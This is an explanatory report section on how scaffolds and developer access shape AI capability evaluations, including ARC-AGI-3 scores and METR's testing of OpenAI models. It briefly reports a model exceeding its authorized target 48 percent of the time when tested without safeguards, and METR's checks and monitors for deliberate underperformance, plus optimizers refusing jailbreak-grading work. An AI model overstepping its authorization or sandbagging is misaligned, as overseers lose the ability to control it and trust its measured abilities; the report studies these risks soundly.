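OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent, so they examined its attempts and found that it spent a long time reasoning before each action but made little progress. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

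OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation. When a conversation gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. With retained reasoning and compaction turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

Outsiders can use both features, which are settings in OpenAI's Responses API, the interface developers use to build on its models. OpenAI recommends them to anyone who wants the best performance. It offered Astra to selected organizations first but planned to add it to the API within days. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, including its approach to both harnesses. The gap therefore comes mostly from documentation and from ARC Prize's decision to test every model through the same plain interface. That decision makes models easier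 to compare, but the resulting Standard score is a poor estimate of the most Astra can do.

Skill still mattered before OpenAI published the explanation. ARC Prize had analyzed GPT-5.5's failures, and OpenAI says this analysis inspired its own. But OpenAI's staff, who knew how the models had been trained, traced the problem to the lost reasoning. They say they have seen the same mistake in another public benchmark. An outside tester who reads the documentation can now avoid the mistake without knowing anything about the training.

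The scores are easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

The developer also controls retained reasoning. If a developer keeps the reasoning hidden, a tester can carry it forward only through that developer's interface. ARC Prize, for example, can have OpenAI's system preserve Astra's reasoning between requests but can't read that reasoning. Outsiders can build some of the other features themselves. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) published an open toolkit that deletes old tool output, condenses the history and gives the model a memory tool. They found that frontier models generally gained more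 from such features than open-source models did.

METR's and ARC Prize's results may differ because of the tasks. In software work, the files record much of what the model has done, so it can recover after losing some of its history. In the Standard harness, anything the model leaves out of its notes may be lost.

### An outside scaffold that solved the games

If memory was the main problem, an outsider could also fix it by giving the model access to files. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, reports doing this with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16 percent. The Strands scaffold saves every game board to a log, and the model can search the log, run commands, and write programs to analyze the game. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across 25 games and completed every level.

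The official 30.16 percent came from ARC Prize's plain scaffold, not Anthropic's best effort, so this is not a clear case of an outsider beating the developer. The 99.95 percent is the toolkit developers' own claim. The number of games matches the public set, which anyone can study in advance, while the official score comes from the semi-private set. ARC Prize also regards results with code tools as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

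Scaffolds tuned to known games can fail badly on new ones. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar environment in a hand-built scaffold and zero on an unfamiliar environment. The Strands scaffold may carry over better because it has general tools, but only a test on unseen games would show whether it does.

### How models and scaffolds fit together

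A fairer test of whether outsiders can beat a developer is to compare their scaffolds with the developer's own product on the same tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tested Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra this way, running each model in its developer's scaffold and in four others: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. The tasks were 120 general terminal tasks (TUA-Bench), 99 professional workflows (ALE-CLI) and 63 hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4).

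The table gives scores in percent. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Model and developer's scaffold | Task set | Developer's scaffold | Average of the other four | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
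| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

The best outside scaffold beat the developer's in four of the six cases, and Astra never got its highest score with Codex. But the developer's scaffold beat the average outside scaffold in five of the six. A tester who can try only one scaffold should therefore probably use the developer's, though one with enough practice tasks to try several may do better.

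Choosing the best of four after seeing the scores also inflates the outside scaffolds' results. Each task counts once, and the leads are small. On Terminal-Bench 4, OpenHands solved five more tasks than Claude Code, and PI solved three more than Codex.

Some differences between scaffolds are too large to dismiss this way. Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, while Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. A tester would rank Opus 5 above Astra in OpenHands but far below it in PI.

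The transcripts help explain why the same scaffold suits one model and not another. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and in 34 runs across two of the task sets, the agent got stuck on a final command that never returned. Astra usually sets its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run after the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three task sets.

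An outsider can find problems like these by reading transcripts, as Li and colleagues did, without help from the models' developers as far as their paper indicates. A developer may already know its model's habits and not need to search for them.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that stronger models did not depend less on their scaffolds, contrary to the prediction Starace recorded before running the experiment. He tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistance questions. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6.

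The 28-point difference leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, and reasoning was off for every model, so the results may not apply to how testers normally use these models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a better model needs less elicitation.

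Other studies found much smaller effects on success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, though part of this may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. A wasteful scaffold could still make a model look weak when the budget is tight.

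At the other extreme, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites success rates from 20 to 80 percent for one model across publicly ranked scaffolds on a terminal benchmark. The size of a scaffold effect depends heavily on how bad the worst scaffold is. Vats and Golev compared three mature products with nearly the same instructions, so a small difference is less surprising.

### What a tester has to ask for

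A tester can choose among public scaffolds without permission, but some of the most important tests require something only the developer can provide.

Developers have access to a version of the model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time when it faced a difficult or impossible task. An outsider who can test only the product with its safeguards on could not have measured this. The "railfree" version that METR received was presumably meant to solve a similar problem.

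Developers also decide who gets looser safeguards. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to expand access and relax these restrictions through its Daybreak program. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners a restricted preview of a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. AISI relied on a similar relationship with a developer to run its cyber tests with the classifiers off.

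Fine-tuning access is harder to get. Fine-tuning was the most reliable way to recover hidden abilities in the auditing game, but METR does not list it among the access it received for either GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statement that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. OpenAI could have made that statement honestly even if training had accidentally taught the model to underperform.

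METR got access to the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and checked 81 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found none. However, the transcripts did not include most of its main time-horizon runs, and METR hopes to check the reasoning in all such runs in the future.

METR also asked OpenAI for facts about the model. It had introduced this kind of "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

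- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results;
- it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools "known to drastically improve performance."

METR did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true. The last one is the closest thing to an insider's guarantee that the elicitation gap is small, but it still allows OpenAI to withhold a technique that improves performance moderately. OpenAI also can't share what its own staff have not noticed. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had to investigate before it realized that two familiar settings were responsible.

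Outside testers can be as short of time as they are of information. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and what turned out to be the final version on November 7. On November 12, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally repeat the evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. An automated search that needs thousands of runs would be hard to fit into such a schedule, especially if the tester had to start again.

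A tester also has to pay for the runs. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 at retail prices, and all twelve exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize accepts computing credits from AI companies only if the companies get no say over its tests. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens.

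Knowing the model better can make testing it cheaper. Astra's runs cost less in the Provider Adapter harness, so a tester who doesn't find the right setting may pay more for a worse estimate.

Access usually comes with conditions. For both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

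The most trusted testers are getting more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models at the time, along with the models' raw reasoning and a wide range of private information. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had also spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. Very few outside groups work this closely with a developer.

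METR's record shows how much evaluation depends on developers' cooperation. METR carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations on its list in partnership with developers. The other three were all of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish weights. A tester with the weights can fine-tune the model, read its reasoning and run it for as long as the hardware allows, without asking anyone. A tester of a closed model has to negotiate that access with the developer.

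### Optimizers that refuse or disappear

Automation also makes testers depend on developers in another way. The strongest optimizers tend to be recent models from the same few companies. In the *HarnessOpt-Bench* comparison, for example, Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best of five optimizers. A tester may therefore need one company's permission to study a model and another's to run the search.

An optimizer that writes scaffolds for hacking or reads answers about explosives may refuse, or its provider's filter may stop it. Most comparisons of meta-agents use harmless tasks such as mathematics, office work and ordinary programming, so it is hard to estimate how often this happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro did comply in the prompt injection competition, where it wrote attacks that succeeded against many defenses, though the team included researchers from Google DeepMind and may have had unusual access.

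The evidence is clearer for models used as scorers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* had three models grade 450 responses to jailbreak attempts, half from GPT-4o and half from Claude Sonnet 4. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran through Anthropic's standard interface without special research access, and a content filter blocked it from scoring 51 responses. Of these, 41 came from GPT-4o, mostly in answer to a request about explosives.

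The missing scores matter because they aren't random. Sonnet 4.5 rated 13.6 percent of the GPT-4o responses it scored as harmful, compared with 42.7 and 44.0 percent for the other two graders. If every unscored GPT-4o response had been harmful, Sonnet 4.5's figure would have risen to about 29 percent, so the refusals could explain only part of the difference. The effect could be worse in an automated search, because a program that treats a missing score as zero would discard the prompts that drew out the most dangerous answers.

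A provider can also withdraw an optimizer. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. The government lifted the directive on June 30, and the interruption lasted about three weeks. A tester using either model to run a search would have had to wait or switch optimizers, and switching would have made the results harder to compare with earlier ones. Terms of use could have a similar effect if they forbid the work a tester wants to automate.

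A monitor based on a developer's own model might miss reasoning that reveals sandbagging if it shares a weakness with the model being tested. To look for sandbagging by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5, another OpenAI model, and manually reviewed what the monitor flagged. The monitor had caught 79 percent of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR also read some of the transcripts by hand, and a tester could add a monitor from another company.

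Testers can avoid much of this by using open-weight models. They can run one on private hardware, train it not to refuse, and keep using the same version indefinitely. The loss in quality may be modest, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 came close to GPT-5.6 Sol as a meta-agent in *Evo-Bench*. But those tasks were harmless, and a model that builds good office tools may have much less knowledge of network attacks. Before relying on an open optimizer for dangerous work, a tester could give it and a closed one the same permitted security exercises and compare their performance.
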